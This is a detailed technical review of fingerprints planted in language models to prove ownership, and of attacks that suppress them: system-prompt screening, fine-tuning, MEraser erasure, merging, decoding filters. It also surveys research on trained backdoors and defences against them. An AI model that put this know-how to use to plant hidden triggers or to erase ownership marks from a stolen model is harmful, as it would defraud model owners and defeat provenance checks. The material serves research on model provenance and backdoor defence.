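Fu and colleagues reran the attack as a baseline for two new attacks. They used Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with ten pairs for each fingerprint, and embedded each fingerprint by full fine-tuning. The ASR, counted over single queries, was 100% for Instructional Fingerprinting and 0% for both Chain & Hash and Implicit Fingerprint, on both models. It was also 0% for CTCC, whose trigger is spread over several turns of a conversation.

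This matches the earlier scores for the same two models after full fine-tuning. But five of the retest's six authors also wrote the original paper, so the retest is not an independent replication. It also leaves out LoRA, the only setting in which GRI had much effect on Chain & Hash.

Chain & Hash probably survived the retest because the models had learned the pairs so thoroughly that they skipped the reasoning and went straight to the memorised answer. Fu and colleagues list a limit of 50 new tokens per answer for their experiments. If this limit also applied to the GRI runs, the secret answer had to appear within the first few lines, which left little room for reasoning.

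Fu and colleagues give a different reason, which is that GRI works by detecting explicit keywords, such as "FINGERPRINT", and fails where the query has none. In the queries they print, the Instructional Fingerprinting set does contain that word. The Chain & Hash queries are casual questions like the one about clouds, and the Implicit Fingerprint queries are step-by-step writing tasks, such as a request for a short sentence about a White House spokesperson who declined an interview. Neither contains a word that points to fingerprinting.

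The keyword explanation therefore fits the retest. It also fits the original LoRA results for Mistral 7B, where the attack removed all ten Instructional Fingerprinting responses but none of the ten from Chain & Hash, so the prompt affected only the responses to conspicuous queries.

Even so, besides the keyword, these queries contain gibberish and ask for decryption, and the expected reply itself mentions a fingerprint. Any of these could lead the model to recognize the query. A direct test would delete only the hint, but neither paper includes one.

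That test might be a problem for owners, because the hint may be part of what triggers the response. In publicly released models with Instructional Fingerprinting, Wu and colleagues replaced most of the gibberish in a query but kept the decryption request and the hint. As few as two Japanese characters sometimes drew the secret reply. These models seem to have learned to react to the wording around the gibberish at least as much as to the gibberish itself. An owner who dropped the hint to get past the screening might also lose the response.

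Keywords cannot explain the losses with LoRA. Chain & Hash questions have no telltale words, yet GRI removed 49 of 86 working responses. Wu and colleagues also tested a simplified version of Implicit Fingerprint, without the step-by-step wording that ties its queries closely to their answers. These queries should not contain fingerprint words either, but GRI reduced the success rate from 61% to 32% with LoRA. With full fine-tuning, it stayed at 82%.

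Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to a poor fit between question and answer, which the reasoning instruction is meant to expose. The LoRA results support this explanation, since the fingerprint with the best-fitting answers lost the fewest responses. But an iris is an equally poor answer to a question about clouds after full fine-tuning, and there Chain & Hash kept 148 of its 149 responses. The evidence suggests that the screening instruction works against conspicuous queries however well the model has learned them, while the reasoning instruction works against ill-fitting answers only if the model has learned them weakly.

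A fingerprint that survives GRI can still be suppressed by other attacks that don't change the model's weights. Fu and colleagues introduced two attacks that combine the outputs of several models, and these suppressed on average 78% and 100% of Implicit Fingerprint responses.

### Similar instructions against malicious backdoors

A company that builds products on someone else's model and cannot change the weights may similarly use the prompt to try to neutralise any malicious backdoor in the model. Wu and colleagues caution that defences against backdoors may not work against fingerprints. These defences are still a useful comparison because researchers have tested them on more kinds of trigger and have often measured their side effects.

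In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the defence most similar to post-generation revision. They trained backdoors into Llama 3 8B that made it misjudge whether a film review was positive or negative, then asked the model to assess its first answer critically and correct it. In a second defence, the model had to describe the review before judging it. The table gives the share of inputs containing the trigger that still produced the attacker's answer, so a low figure means the defence worked.

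| Trigger | No defence | Model reviews its own answer | Model describes the input first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 99.7% | 23.4% | 9.7% |
| A fixed sentence | 100% | 30.7% | 64.9% |
| Biblical style | 98.7% | 38.4% | 35.5% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 95.2% | 28.2% | 24.5% |
| A changed task instruction | 100% | 1.2% | 4.7% |

Accuracy on clean reviews stayed between 96% and 97% throughout. So a prompt can suppress a backdoor in the weights without harming performance on a narrow task. But most triggers still worked on a quarter or more of the inputs under at least one of the two defences.

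Mo and colleagues also put worked examples with explanations into the prompt of a backdoored Llama 2 7B. On film reviews, the examples cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 99% to 10%, but cut that of a fixed-sentence trigger only from 99% to 53%. When the task was sorting questions into six types, the fixed-sentence trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 0.2%, but accuracy on clean questions also fell, from 97% to 89%.

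The success rates for film reviews do not predict how well a similar prompt would suppress a fingerprint. A film review has one correct label out of two, and the model knows the task well, so a prompt that encourages some thinking may be enough to restore the right answer. Suppressing a fingerprint may be harder because a question such as one about a favourite cloud has no correct answer to restore. In another respect it may be easier, because a host hiding a fingerprint needs only a plausible reply, while a company defending itself needs the right label.

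Reasoning instructions have a more mixed record. *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) adds a worked example that leads the model through each option of a multiple-choice question, then checks for contradictions between the reasoning, the new answer and the model's original answer. On GPT-4 this caught between 86% and 95% of triggered inputs, while only asking the model to explain its decision caught no more than 15%.

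One of their examples shows why reasoning alone may not stop a planted response. The model is asked what one can estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. It correctly reasons that comparing the two can give the distance, but then chooses size, the answer the backdoor is meant to produce. Li and colleagues catch the contradiction because they check for it in a separate step, which GRI lacks.

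The check also raised false alarms, which give some idea of how a reasoning instruction might affect ordinary answers. On GPT-4, it flagged 3% of clean science questions but 57% of clean algebra problems. The team attributes many of the math errors to the model's own unreliable reasoning.

These results cover only backdoors that the attacker had planted in the prompt, not in the weights. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) later tested Chain-of-Scrutiny on five backdoors that they had trained into models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy was between 49% and 54% on an even mix of triggered and clean inputs, which is about chance. Several of these backdoors change how the model behaves, for example by making it comply with harmful requests. A model can reason consistently towards compliance, so there may be no contradiction for Chain-of-Scrutiny to detect.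 A fingerprint response that ignores the question should be easier to spot, so the failure is weaker evidence against reasoning checks on fingerprints than the accuracy figures suggest.

Shen and colleagues also asked backdoored models to name their own triggers. Before special training, the two models in their first test scored zero, however many guesses they had. If a model cannot report its own trigger, GRI's screening instruction can only make it check for general signs of a fingerprint query, and a casual question about clouds shows no such signs.

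Screening works much better when the checking model has a list of likely triggers. Shen and colleagues used further training to make the models output likely triggers, then gave the list to a separate model that inspected incoming messages. It classified 89% to 100% of messages correctly. But that training rewards guesses that produce the backdoor's known effect, such as compliance with a harmful request. A host that does not know the fingerprint response would not know which guesses to reward.

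Even a good screen can produce many false positives on a large service. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024) describes a related check, in which language models looked for hidden rules in the prompts of customised chatbots. GPT-3.5 found every planted rule but also flagged 5.8% of the clean prompts. At that rate, screening the roughly 3 million chatbots then available would have wrongly flagged about 174,000 of them.

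## What the attack costs compared with fine-tuning and other removal methods

Wu and colleagues call the cost of their GRI prompt negligible because the host changes no weights and needs no extra processors, but they did not measure it. Trying a prompt takes almost no resources, but the host must process it with every request, whereas fine-tuning is done once. The methods also differ widely in how many fingerprint responses they stop.

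### What each method requires

The main alternatives are further training on ordinary data, training aimed at the fingerprint itself, averaging the weights with those of another model, and filtering the answer while the model writes it. *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a targeted training procedure that needs fewer than 1,000 examples.

| | Prompt change | Ordinary fine-tuning | MEraser | Model merging | Filtering at decoding time |
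|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | System prompt | Weights | Weights | Weights of two compatible models | Token probabilities, or several models |
| Data | None | 300 to 52,000 examples in the tests | 900 examples | None | None for most versions |
| Computing before launch | None | One training run | Two short training runs | Averaging the weights | Little or none |
| Engineering work | Writing and testing text | Moderate | Moderate, with settings to adjust | Low, with trial and error | High, since it changes the serving software |
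| Added cost per request | Longer input, often longer output | None | None | None | From slight to about triple the computing |
| Loss of utility | Unmeasured for GRI | Depends on the data, and may be a gain | Small to substantial | Depends on the other model | Mostly under 10% |
| How to undo it | Delete the text | Restore the old weights | Restore the old weights | Restore the old weights | Switch it off |
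| Useful knowledge of the fingerprint | Its general type | None | Its general type | None | Its general type |

None of these methods requires the secret pairs, but a reseller without the weights can only change the system prompt or filter finished answers.

### The price of 300 extra tokens

Take a service that handles a million requests a day and adds 300 tokens to its system prompt. The model then reads 300 million extra input tokens a day. It also writes more, because GRI asks for step-by-step reasoning. The added daily cost is

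C = R · (a · pᵢ + b · pₒ)

where R is the number of requests, a and b are the extra input and output tokens per request, and pᵢ and pₒ are the prices per token.

Gloaguen and colleagues estimate that 1,000 queries with answers of up to 200 tokens cost about $0.20. If every answer reaches that limit, output costs about $1 per million tokens. The other two figures, $0.20 per million input tokens and 100 extra output tokens per request, are assumptions for illustration.

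Prompt caching reduces the input cost of a fixed system prompt. The software stores its work on the start of a prompt and reuses it when the next request starts the same way. The example assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, or $0.02 per million.

This estimate assumes that the fine-tuning run costs $100 for processor time and $5,000 for the extra days of engineering and testing. Zhang and colleagues ran MEraser on four consumer graphics cards, so $100 is probably a high estimate for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

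| Prompt | Added cost per day | Days until it has cost $100 | Days until it has cost $5,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching, no extra output | $60 | 1.7 | 85 |
| Caching, no extra output | $6 | 17 | 850 |
| No caching, 100 extra output tokens | $160 | 0.6 | 32 |
| Caching, 100 extra output tokens | $106 | 0.9 | 48 |

With caching and reasoning, the total cost of using the prompt exceeds the cost of the processors for fine-tuning within a day, and the cost of the whole fine-tuning project in about seven weeks. The extra output makes up 94% of the prompt's cost, so the length of the reasoning affects the cost far more than the length of the prompt does. At 10,000 requests a day, the prompt would stay cheaper than the whole project for about 13 years.

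A host with its own processors pays for capacity and electricity instead of a list price, so its costs will differ. A larger model raises token and training costs but adds less to the engineers' time, so the break-even point comes sooner.

The host could save most of the money by dropping the reasoning instruction, but the remaining screening instruction does little against fingerprint queries that look like ordinary questions. The one-sentence persona and topic prompts that stopped Instructional Fingerprinting are even cheaper, but they change every answer paying users receive.

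All of this assumes that the prompt and the fine-tuning run would both stop the fingerprint, which neither does reliably.

### Why fine-tuning results disagree

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their 15 models on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers. They used the fully fine-tuned versions, which had given nearly every fingerprint response before any attack. The table shows the mean share of single queries that still produced the fingerprint response after training on Alpaca.

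| Fingerprint | After Alpaca | After Alpaca, with the GRI prompt | After merging with a clean copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 98% | 0% | 73% |
| Chain & Hash | 75% | 55% | 73% |
| Implicit Fingerprint | 92% | 90% | 85% |

Instructional Fingerprinting, the easiest to suppress with a prompt, was the hardest to remove by fine-tuning. It even outlasted Implicit Fingerprint.

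Gloaguen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. After full fine-tuning on Alpaca, their detection check for Instructional Fingerprinting failed in every run on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, and succeeded in one of five runs on Llama-3.1-8B. Across three datasets, three models and two training methods, Instructional Fingerprinting scored zero in 10 of the 18 combinations and 1.0 in only one. Scalable Fingerprinting scored zero in 17.

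Neither the way the two teams counted successes nor their choice of models can explain the gap between their results. Gloaguen and colleagues count whole detection runs, which favours the owner, so counting single queries would have made the fingerprint look weaker. Both teams tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, and Wu and colleagues report that both models kept all ten responses.

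The format of the fingerprint query is a more likely cause. Gloaguen and colleagues embedded the fingerprint in each model's own chat format, and later instruction training presumably used the same format. Every Alpaca example would then have changed how the model begins an answer in the format the owner uses to check for the fingerprint. In the examples that Wu and colleagues print, the query follows the old stock text about a curious user and a polite assistant. Alpaca does not contain that text, so further training may not have changed how the model responds to it.

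The amount of training may matter too. Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned on Alpaca for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002, while Wu and colleagues describe their learning rate only as large. Repeating one team's fine-tuning on the other team's fingerprinted models would distinguish between these explanations.

Results from other tests conflict just as much. Instructional Fingerprinting kept a perfect score in *DNF* (2026) after two rounds of LoRA training on 5,000 examples each, but was unreliable in *KinGuard* (2026) after two passes of LoRA training over any of three datasets. In both papers, Chain & Hash disappeared completely. Zhang and colleagues removed it with only 300 ordinary examples, but Fu and colleagues removed none of it with a 52,000-example variant of Alpaca.

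The method used to embed the fingerprint may explain those last two results. Zhang and colleagues embedded Chain & Hash with LoRA, while Fu and colleagues embedded it with full fine-tuning.

*KinGuard* and *DNF* propose new fingerprints and compare them with older ones, usually in their own reimplementations, so an older method's poor score may partly reflect how carefully the team embedded it. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also evaluates its own method, reporting that in most models its fingerprints survived fine-tuning on Alpaca and on medical conversations.

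### Fine-tuning first, then the prompt

Chain & Hash gives the best evidence that the GRI prompt and Alpaca training can reinforce each other. On the fully fine-tuned models, GRI alone removed one of the 149 working Chain & Hash responses. After Alpaca training, the models still gave 112 responses, and adding the GRI prompt removed 30 of them. On the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, neither attack alone removed any responses, but together they removed eight out of ten.

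Alpaca teaches a model to follow instructions, including those in the attack. This may explain some of the losses, but it is probably not the main cause. The base models lost 18 of 69 responses (26%), almost the same share as the instruction-tuned models, which lost 12 of 43 (28%). The base models should have lost far more if learning to follow instructions were the main cause, since the instruction-tuned models could already do that.

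More likely, fine-tuning weakened the secret answers without always removing them, so the system prompt could suppress them more easily, as with fingerprints embedded by LoRA.

A host that already plans to fine-tune the model for its own business only needs to add the system prompt to carry out the combined attack. However, the attack reduced Implicit Fingerprint only from 92% to 90%.

### Targeted erasure with MEraser

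MEraser trains the fingerprinted model in two phases. Zhang and colleagues first shuffle the questions and answers in a multilingual dataset so that no answer fits its question, and train the model on 300 of these mismatched pairs. This disrupts memorised links between inputs and outputs, including those that form the fingerprint. They then train the model on 600 correct pairs to repair the damage.

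Both phases use LoRA. The first takes 5 to 50 passes over its data and the second takes 5 to 10, so training uses at most 21,000 examples, counting repeats. That is fewer than half the examples in one pass through Alpaca.

The procedure removed every fingerprint response from three models with about 7 billion parameters. This held for all three fingerprints tested: Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash, and UTF, which builds its secret pairs from vocabulary entries that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Instructional Fingerprinting took the most mismatched pairs to remove. About 40% of its responses remained after 100 pairs, about 14% after 200, and none after 300.

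It also reduced quality the most. Zhang and colleagues measure quality by perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave each token. For the Llama 2 model with Instructional Fingerprinting, perplexity rose from 4.80 to 17.33 in the first phase and ended at 7.31 after the repair. On AmberChat, it ended at more than twice its starting value.

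Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the final values as close to the original ones. One of their later tables gives 4.72 for what appears to be the same repaired Llama 2 model, which would support that description, but they do not explain the discrepancy. With the other two fingerprints, perplexity ended lower than it began, perhaps because embedding the fingerprints had already harmed the models.

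The attack moderately lowers benchmark scores. On Mistral 7B with UTF, scores on five tests of reasoning and language fell by 4% to 16% relative to the fingerprinted model. With Chain & Hash, four scores fell by up to 10% and one rose. Increasing the repair set from 600 to 1,000 examples brought only small gains.

Fu and colleagues repeated the attack on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B and removed 59 of 60 responses, including all 20 from Implicit Fingerprint. They object that MEraser needs different training settings for different fingerprints. Zhang and colleagues confirm this, with learning rates that vary tenfold. A host that doesn't know which method the owner used must guess or choose the harshest settings and accept the damage.

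Zhang and colleagues also tried training the first phase once, on a model without a fingerprint, and adding the resulting LoRA matrices to fingerprinted models. In most cases this removed every fingerprint response, but 37.5% remained for UTF. This approach would save some training for a host with many stolen models, but only if they all derive from the same base model and the host can get a copy without a fingerprint. For a leaked proprietary model, such a copy may not be available.

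### Merging and pruning

Merging takes the least compute of the methods that change the weights, because it involves no training. If the clean model has weights W and the fingerprinted one has W + Δ, their average is W + Δ/2, which halves the change that embedded the fingerprint.

Wu and colleagues found that in 44 of 45 combinations of model and fingerprint, the merged model gave either all ten fingerprint responses or none. This is odd for Chain & Hash, because its ten responses differ and one would expect some to survive and others to fail.

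The retest by Fu and colleagues contradicts these results on the same base models. For Implicit Fingerprint, Wu and colleagues found that an equal merge removed every response from Mistral 7B and none from Qwen2.5-7B, while Fu and colleagues found the reverse. Fu and colleagues also report that an equal merge removed every Instructional Fingerprinting response from Qwen2.5-7B, but ratios of 4:6 and 6:4 removed none. Simple dilution would not produce this pattern, because one of those two ratios dilutes the fingerprint more than an equal merge does and should remove at least as many responses.

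In both papers the second model was a copy of the first without the fingerprint. A host that had such a copy could just run it. A merge with a different model built on the same base is more realistic. Zhang and colleagues merged Llama 2 with a mathematics model, which removed Instructional Fingerprinting completely but left more than half of Chain & Hash. *KinGuard* used the same mathematics model and found that both fingerprints disappeared quickly, whereas *DNF*, which used Mistral, found Instructional Fingerprinting the more durable of the two. Merging takes little compute, but a host has no good way to predict how well it will remove a fingerprint.

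Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, can make a model cheaper to run. When Gloaguen and colleagues pruned half the weights, both Instructional Fingerprinting and Scalable Fingerprinting scored zero on all three models. Pruning a fifth of them gave mixed results. When the weights were stored at 4-bit precision, also a common way to save money, Instructional Fingerprinting still scored 1.0 in every case.

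### Filtering while the model writes

A host that controls the serving software can change how tokens are chosen without changing the weights. Models give memorised answers with unusually high confidence, so the adaptive attacks by Nasery and colleagues steer the model away from its most probable tokens near the start of the answer. Doing this to every request harms ordinary answers, especially short factual ones, so the attacks avoid only tokens whose probability is suspiciously high.

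This attack reached an ASR of 100% against Instructional Fingerprinting and Scalable Fingerprinting, with a relative utility loss of less than 5%. Against Chain & Hash, the ASR was 95% and the loss was under 6%. The ASR was also 100% against Implicit Fingerprint, which had withstood GRI well, with a loss of 5% to 10% depending on how strictly the owner compares answers. Utility is the average accuracy on four benchmarks, measured on models without fingerprints.

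The simpler versions of the attack add almost no computation. A stronger version explores several possible answers before writing the real one, so it needs more computation per request. In the tests, the verifier usually saw only the first 24 tokens of a reply. The tests also left out reasoning models, which write at length before answering.

Owners cannot easily avoid the attack by training the fingerprint less firmly. Nasery and colleagues point out that less confident responses are easier to lose in later fine-tuning, so an owner has to trade resistance to the attack against resistance to fine-tuning.

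Fu and colleagues use several models instead. In their token filter attack, three models jointly propose each token, and the software mostly discards candidates to which only one model assigns a high probability. A fingerprint response that only one model has learned therefore rarely appears in the output. In their sentence verification attack, each model writes a full answer, then picks the lowest-perplexity answer from the other models. The user receives the answer picked most often.

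The token filter stopped every fingerprint response for all three fingerprints on six models. Sentence verification stopped 98% of responses for Instructional Fingerprinting and all of them for Chain & Hash. It was weaker against Implicit Fingerprint and when all the models carried the same type of fingerprint. Accuracy on six benchmarks mostly held steady or improved. Combining the models without the filter gave attack success rates anywhere from 0% to 100%.

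These attacks are expensive to run. At the prices assumed above, generating a million 200-token answers a day costs $200, and running two more models of similar size would add roughly $400 a day, nearly four times what the cached prompt with reasoning adds.

The host also needs two other good models. Fu and colleagues chose their strongest models as helpers, and when the main model was clearly weaker, the sentence-level ensemble never beat the best helper. A host in that position would do better to drop the stolen model. If the stolen model is much stronger than anything else available, the helpers may make the results worse.

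A less demanding option is to use a single reference model. Zhang and colleagues tested CleanGen, which compares the main model's token probabilities with those of a second model, and it stopped all three of their fingerprints. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such filtering barely reduced utility but doubled the computing, since both models must stay in memory.

A separate model can also screen the text. Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether messages looked like fingerprint checks. It caught the queries and replies of Instructional Fingerprinting but none of the natural-looking queries of Scalable Fingerprinting. It wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of ordinary messages, but that could still mean thousands of wrongly blocked requests a day on a service as large as the one in the example.

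### What a cheap attempt buys

A system prompt is an attractive first attempt because the host can write it in an afternoon, apply it to a model whose weights it does not have, and delete it if customers complain. It may be enough against conspicuous queries like those of Instructional Fingerprinting.

Fine-tuning combined with GRI still left 14 of the 15 models giving at least one secret answer in ten when the Chain & Hash fingerprint was firmly embedded. If the owner treats a single match as proof, the host has done the work of both attacks and still failed on all but one model.

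The host would not know this, because it cannot send the secret queries. It could plant a fingerprint of the same type in its own copy and test the attack on that, since the methods are public. But the test is informative only if the host embeds the fingerprint as firmly as the owner did. For example, a host that tested GRI on a Chain & Hash fingerprint embedded with LoRA would badly overestimate how well the prompt suppresses one embedded by full fine-tuning.

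## How fingerprints are built to survive changed system prompts

A model's owner can prepare for changed system prompts before release by choosing what the model trains on, what the secret response looks like and how to check for it later. Chain & Hash trains the model to give the response under many system prompts. Implicit Fingerprint pairs each query with a response that suits it, so an instruction to answer sensibly doesn't steer the model away from that response. Gloaguen and colleagues give the model a slight bias in word choice across a whole domain, such as everything written in French, instead of using fixed responses. All three designs did well in their inventors' tests, and Nasery and colleagues have attacked all three.

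### Training under many system prompts

Chain & Hash starts with ten questions and a list of 256 short responses, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt". To match them, the owner takes each question qᵢ, the full set of questions Q and the response list R, and computes

Hᵢ = Hash(qᵢ ‖ Q ‖ R)  and  j = Hᵢ mod 256

where ‖ means joining texts end to end. The response to qᵢ is entry j on the list. Every hash includes the whole set Q, so changing one word in one question reassigns all ten responses.

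The hash guards against false claims but does nothing against system prompts. Because of it, someone who notices an odd answer from a model can't simply declare it a fingerprint. Russinovich and colleagues put the chance of guessing all k responses at (1/256)ᵏ, or about 1 in 10²⁴ for ten questions. But they accept two matches out of ten as proof, which weakens this protection. A false claimant could collect ten questions that a model already answers with words from the list, then reorder the list until the hash's choice matches the model's answers to two of the questions. That would take about 1,500 attempts on average, which a laptop could complete in well under a second. Requiring more matches would make this harder but would also make the fingerprint easier to suppress.

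The resistance to system prompts comes from the training data. The owner has GPT-4 write a varied set of system prompts and adds them to each fingerprint question, keeping the response the same. The model learns to override the system prompt when it sees one of these questions. For base models, which have not yet learned to follow system prompts, the owner instead varies the chat format, using the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi-3 formats.

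The owner also surrounds each question q with random padding. The model trains on a ‖ q ‖ b ‖ r, where a and b are strings of two to five random tokens, so it learns to give the response r despite the padding. Russinovich and colleagues credit the padding mainly with helping the fingerprint survive later fine-tuning.

The training objective is

L = L_fp + λ · L_KL

The first term is the sum of −log p(r | s, a, q, b) over all the pairs, system prompts and paddings. The second term preserves the rest of the model's behaviour by penalising the new model for departing from the original model's answers to ordinary questions, including some on the same subjects as the fingerprint questions. The penalty is the KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) over five top-scoring tokens at each step. Russinovich and colleagues set λ to 1 and train until every response has a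 probability of at least 90%.

This takes much longer than Instructional Fingerprinting, which takes less than a minute on one processor. On eight processors, six runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct took between 66 minutes and about ten hours. The base version of the same model took about eight minutes, so most of the chat model's training time probably goes into teaching it to disregard its instructions.

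### Results under seven test prompts

Russinovich and colleagues measured fingerprint strength, the probability that the model gives the expected response, under seven system prompts. One describes a plain helpful assistant and another a courteous one. The others ask for pirate speech, a fixed opening sentence, a snarky persona, the prefix "ANSWER:", or a scripted refusal of every question that isn't about the weather.

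The pirate and weather prompts defeated the fingerprint on every model when training did not include varied prompts. After training with varied prompts, fingerprints whose questions were strings of ten random tokens kept a strength above 99% under all seven prompts. Fingerprints with natural questions averaged 82.8% and varied more. The table shows how many trials the owner needs with natural questions for a 99% chance of seeing at least two different correct responses. A trial appears to mean one pass through all ten questions.

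| System prompt | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Phi-3-mini | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Courteous assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pirate | 4 | 21 | 1 |
| Fixed opening sentence | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Snarky persona | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weather only | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| "ANSWER:" prefix | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Repeating the questions helps only if the host's software picks tokens at random. If it always picks the most probable token, every pass through the questions gives the same answers. The owner would then have to rely on whichever responses were still the most probable under the host's prompt.

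It is unclear how well this training carries over to unfamiliar prompts, because Russinovich and colleagues do not say whether they kept the seven test prompts out of training. When asked for a varied training set, GPT-4 could easily have written a pirate prompt like the one in the test. The best evidence comes from a version of the fingerprint with random questions, which they trained under only six system prompts. It stayed strong under all seven test prompts, so at least one of them must have been new to it, though that one could have been the plain helpful-assistant prompt. Versions with natural questions needed more training prompts. None of the seven test prompts resembles GRI's screening instruction.

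Fingerprint questions made of random tokens are the most reliable when the system prompt changes, but a host can filter them out because ordinary users don't type them. Natural questions get past such a filter, but the system prompt has more effect on the model's answers to them.

Later fine-tuning can reverse which type of question needs fewer trials. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on medical conversations, natural questions needed at most two trials under any of the test prompts, while random ones needed up to 25. The worst result was 270 trials, for natural questions under the "ANSWER:" prompt after the base version of Llama-3-8B was trained on Alpaca. Even that figure assumes the owner can adapt the queries' chat format to the fine-tuned model.

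Russinovich and colleagues also embedded their fingerprint with LoRA, and the owner never needed more than two trials under any test prompt. But in the GRI experiments, Chain & Hash embedded with LoRA gave only 57% of its fingerprint responses even before the attack. This weakness probably came from how firmly the GRI team trained the pairs, not from LoRA.

The same test prompts also weakened older fingerprints. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the strength of Instructional Fingerprinting fell below 0.04 under the courteous prompt and below 0.0001 under the more demanding ones. Scalable Fingerprinting fell from 100% to under 10% when the prompt changed the model's style. Training the pairs in the model's chat format, an option in its software, raised this to about 90%, but the model then stopped following system prompts reliably on ordinary questions.

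Any owner who trains a model to override its system prompt risks the same side effect. In Chain & Hash, the KL term should limit it, and scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, changed by less than 1.5% on the three chat models. But IFEval mostly puts its instructions in the user's message, so it is a weak test of obedience to system prompts. Russinovich and colleagues also found that fingerprint responses leaked into answers to other questions under changed system prompts, but in fewer than 1% of cases.

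### Responses that fit the question

The owner of an Implicit Fingerprint creates the response in each pair first. The owner converts a statement of ownership into a string of bits, and a language model writes a short text whose wording encodes those bits. This is a form of steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

Wu and colleagues use adaptive dynamic grouping. At each step, the software sorts the possible next tokens into groups with roughly equal total probability, and the next bits of the hidden message determine which group it uses. Suppose the text ends in "global" and the candidates are "warming" at 30%, "trade" at 20%, "health" at 30% and "bleaching" at 20% (all numbers invented). The first two form group 0 and the last two form group 1. If the next bit is 1, only "health" and "bleaching" remain, and their probabilities become 60% and 40%.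 Since one candidate is now above 50%, the software hides no more bits at this step and picks between the two at random.

If the message bits look like coin tosses, "bleaching" still has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, the same as in ordinary text, so a host that studied the word frequencies would find nothing odd.

The hidden bits don't help the response survive a changed system prompt, though. Nasery and colleagues point out that the verifier compares the model's output with the expected text without decoding anything. The bits might help the owner in a dispute by showing that the expected text carries a message about ownership.

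A fingerprint's survival depends on its query. A language model drafts the query from the topic, style and context of the secret response, and lays it out as a series of steps. In one example, the query asks for a very short summary of discussions in scientific journals, and the steps specify about ten words covering environmental issues from 2014 and 2015, fossil fuels, bleaching and a journal's request for anonymity. The secret response is a ten-word sentence that meets these requirements.

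The owner then puts the query to the target model. If the model's natural answer is too close to the secret response, a language model revises the query and the owner tries again. The owner wants a query that the secret response fits but that an unmarked model would answer in different words. (The published pseudocode stops the loop when the two answers are too similar, which contradicts the description and is presumably a mistake.) A person checks each finished pair, so producing many of them is slow.

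The rounds of revision make the fingerprint only slightly more resistant. Before revision and selection, 95.6% of single queries got the right response without an attack, and 94.4% did under GRI. Afterwards, both figures were 100%.

An instruction to answer sensibly does less harm to such a pair because the secret response is itself a sensible answer. The ratio between the probabilities of two possible tokens depends only on the difference between their scores:

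p(secret) / p(rival) = e^(score of secret − score of rival)

The Chain & Hash question about a favourite cloud shape has the secret answer "Iris". If the instruction adds 2 points to "cumulus" and nothing to "Iris", the probability of "Iris" relative to "cumulus" shrinks by a factor of e², or about 7. In an Implicit Fingerprint pair, the instruction should add about as much to the secret summary as to any other good summary, so their relative probabilities stay roughly the same. The GRI results fit this account, although they show an advantage over Chain & Hash only where LoRA had embedded both fingerprints weakly.

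The protection probably extends only to instructions that the response already satisfies. A ten-word English summary would not satisfy a system prompt that tells the model to talk like a pirate, start with a company's name or write about the weather, and Wu and colleagues tested no such prompts. The check also requires an exact match on a whole sentence, so even a small change of style could make it fail.

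Implicit Fingerprint also depends closely on the wording of the query. When Wu and colleagues removed some of the steps from the journal query, the model gave an ordinary answer. They count this as an advantage, because users won't trigger the fingerprint by accident. But it suggests that a host could break the fingerprint by having another model shorten or rewrite each message before passing it on.

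### A bias in word choice across a whole domain

The statistical fingerprint from Gloaguen and colleagues uses a red-green watermark, not a secret sentence that a system prompt could displace. A secret key and the previous token determine which 25% of the vocabulary is green and which 75% is red. The watermark adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, so the model picks green tokens more often. The division changes after each token, and only someone with the key can work out which tokens were green.

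The size of the effect depends on how much choice the model has. If the green tokens have a total probability g without the watermark, their probability with it is

g·e^δ / (g·e^δ + 1 − g)

With δ = 4, the value used in the main experiments, the probability of a green token rises from 25% to about 95%. But if the model is nearly certain of a red token, so that g is only 0.1%, the probability rises to only about 5%. The bias therefore shows up much more where many words would do, as in general conversation, than where only one answer is right.

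Watermarks of this kind normally run in the serving software, which a hostile host would just switch off. So Gloaguen and colleagues train the bias into the weights. They keep a frozen copy of the original model, whose probabilities are p₀, and train the new model p to imitate a watermarked version of that copy on French text:

L_watermark = Σₜ KL( watermarked p₀ , p )

where the sum runs over the positions in the text. On text from outside the domain they use a different penalty:

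L_reg = Σₜ Σᵥ max( p(v) − p₀(v), 0 )

This sums any increase in probability from the original model to the new one over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero only if the two models agree exactly. The total objective is L_watermark + λ · L_reg. Training uses about 82 million tokens, compared with 0.7 million for Instructional Fingerprinting, but still costs only about $6 per model.

To check a suspect model, the verifier sends it up to 1,000 ordinary French questions and tests whether the combined replies contain more green tokens than chance would explain. The host can change the system prompt but not the language of the questions, so every query stays inside the trained domain. A system prompt that tells the model to talk like a pirate changes which words are plausible, but the fingerprint still makes the green ones more likely.

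The fingerprint success rate, counted over whole detection runs, was 1.0 (120 of 120) across all three models and all eight system prompts. The instruction to answer only in English targeted this design most directly. Most replies were in English, a language in which the second penalty had taught the model to behave normally. But the model had still read the French question, and a weaker form of the bias carried over into the English text.

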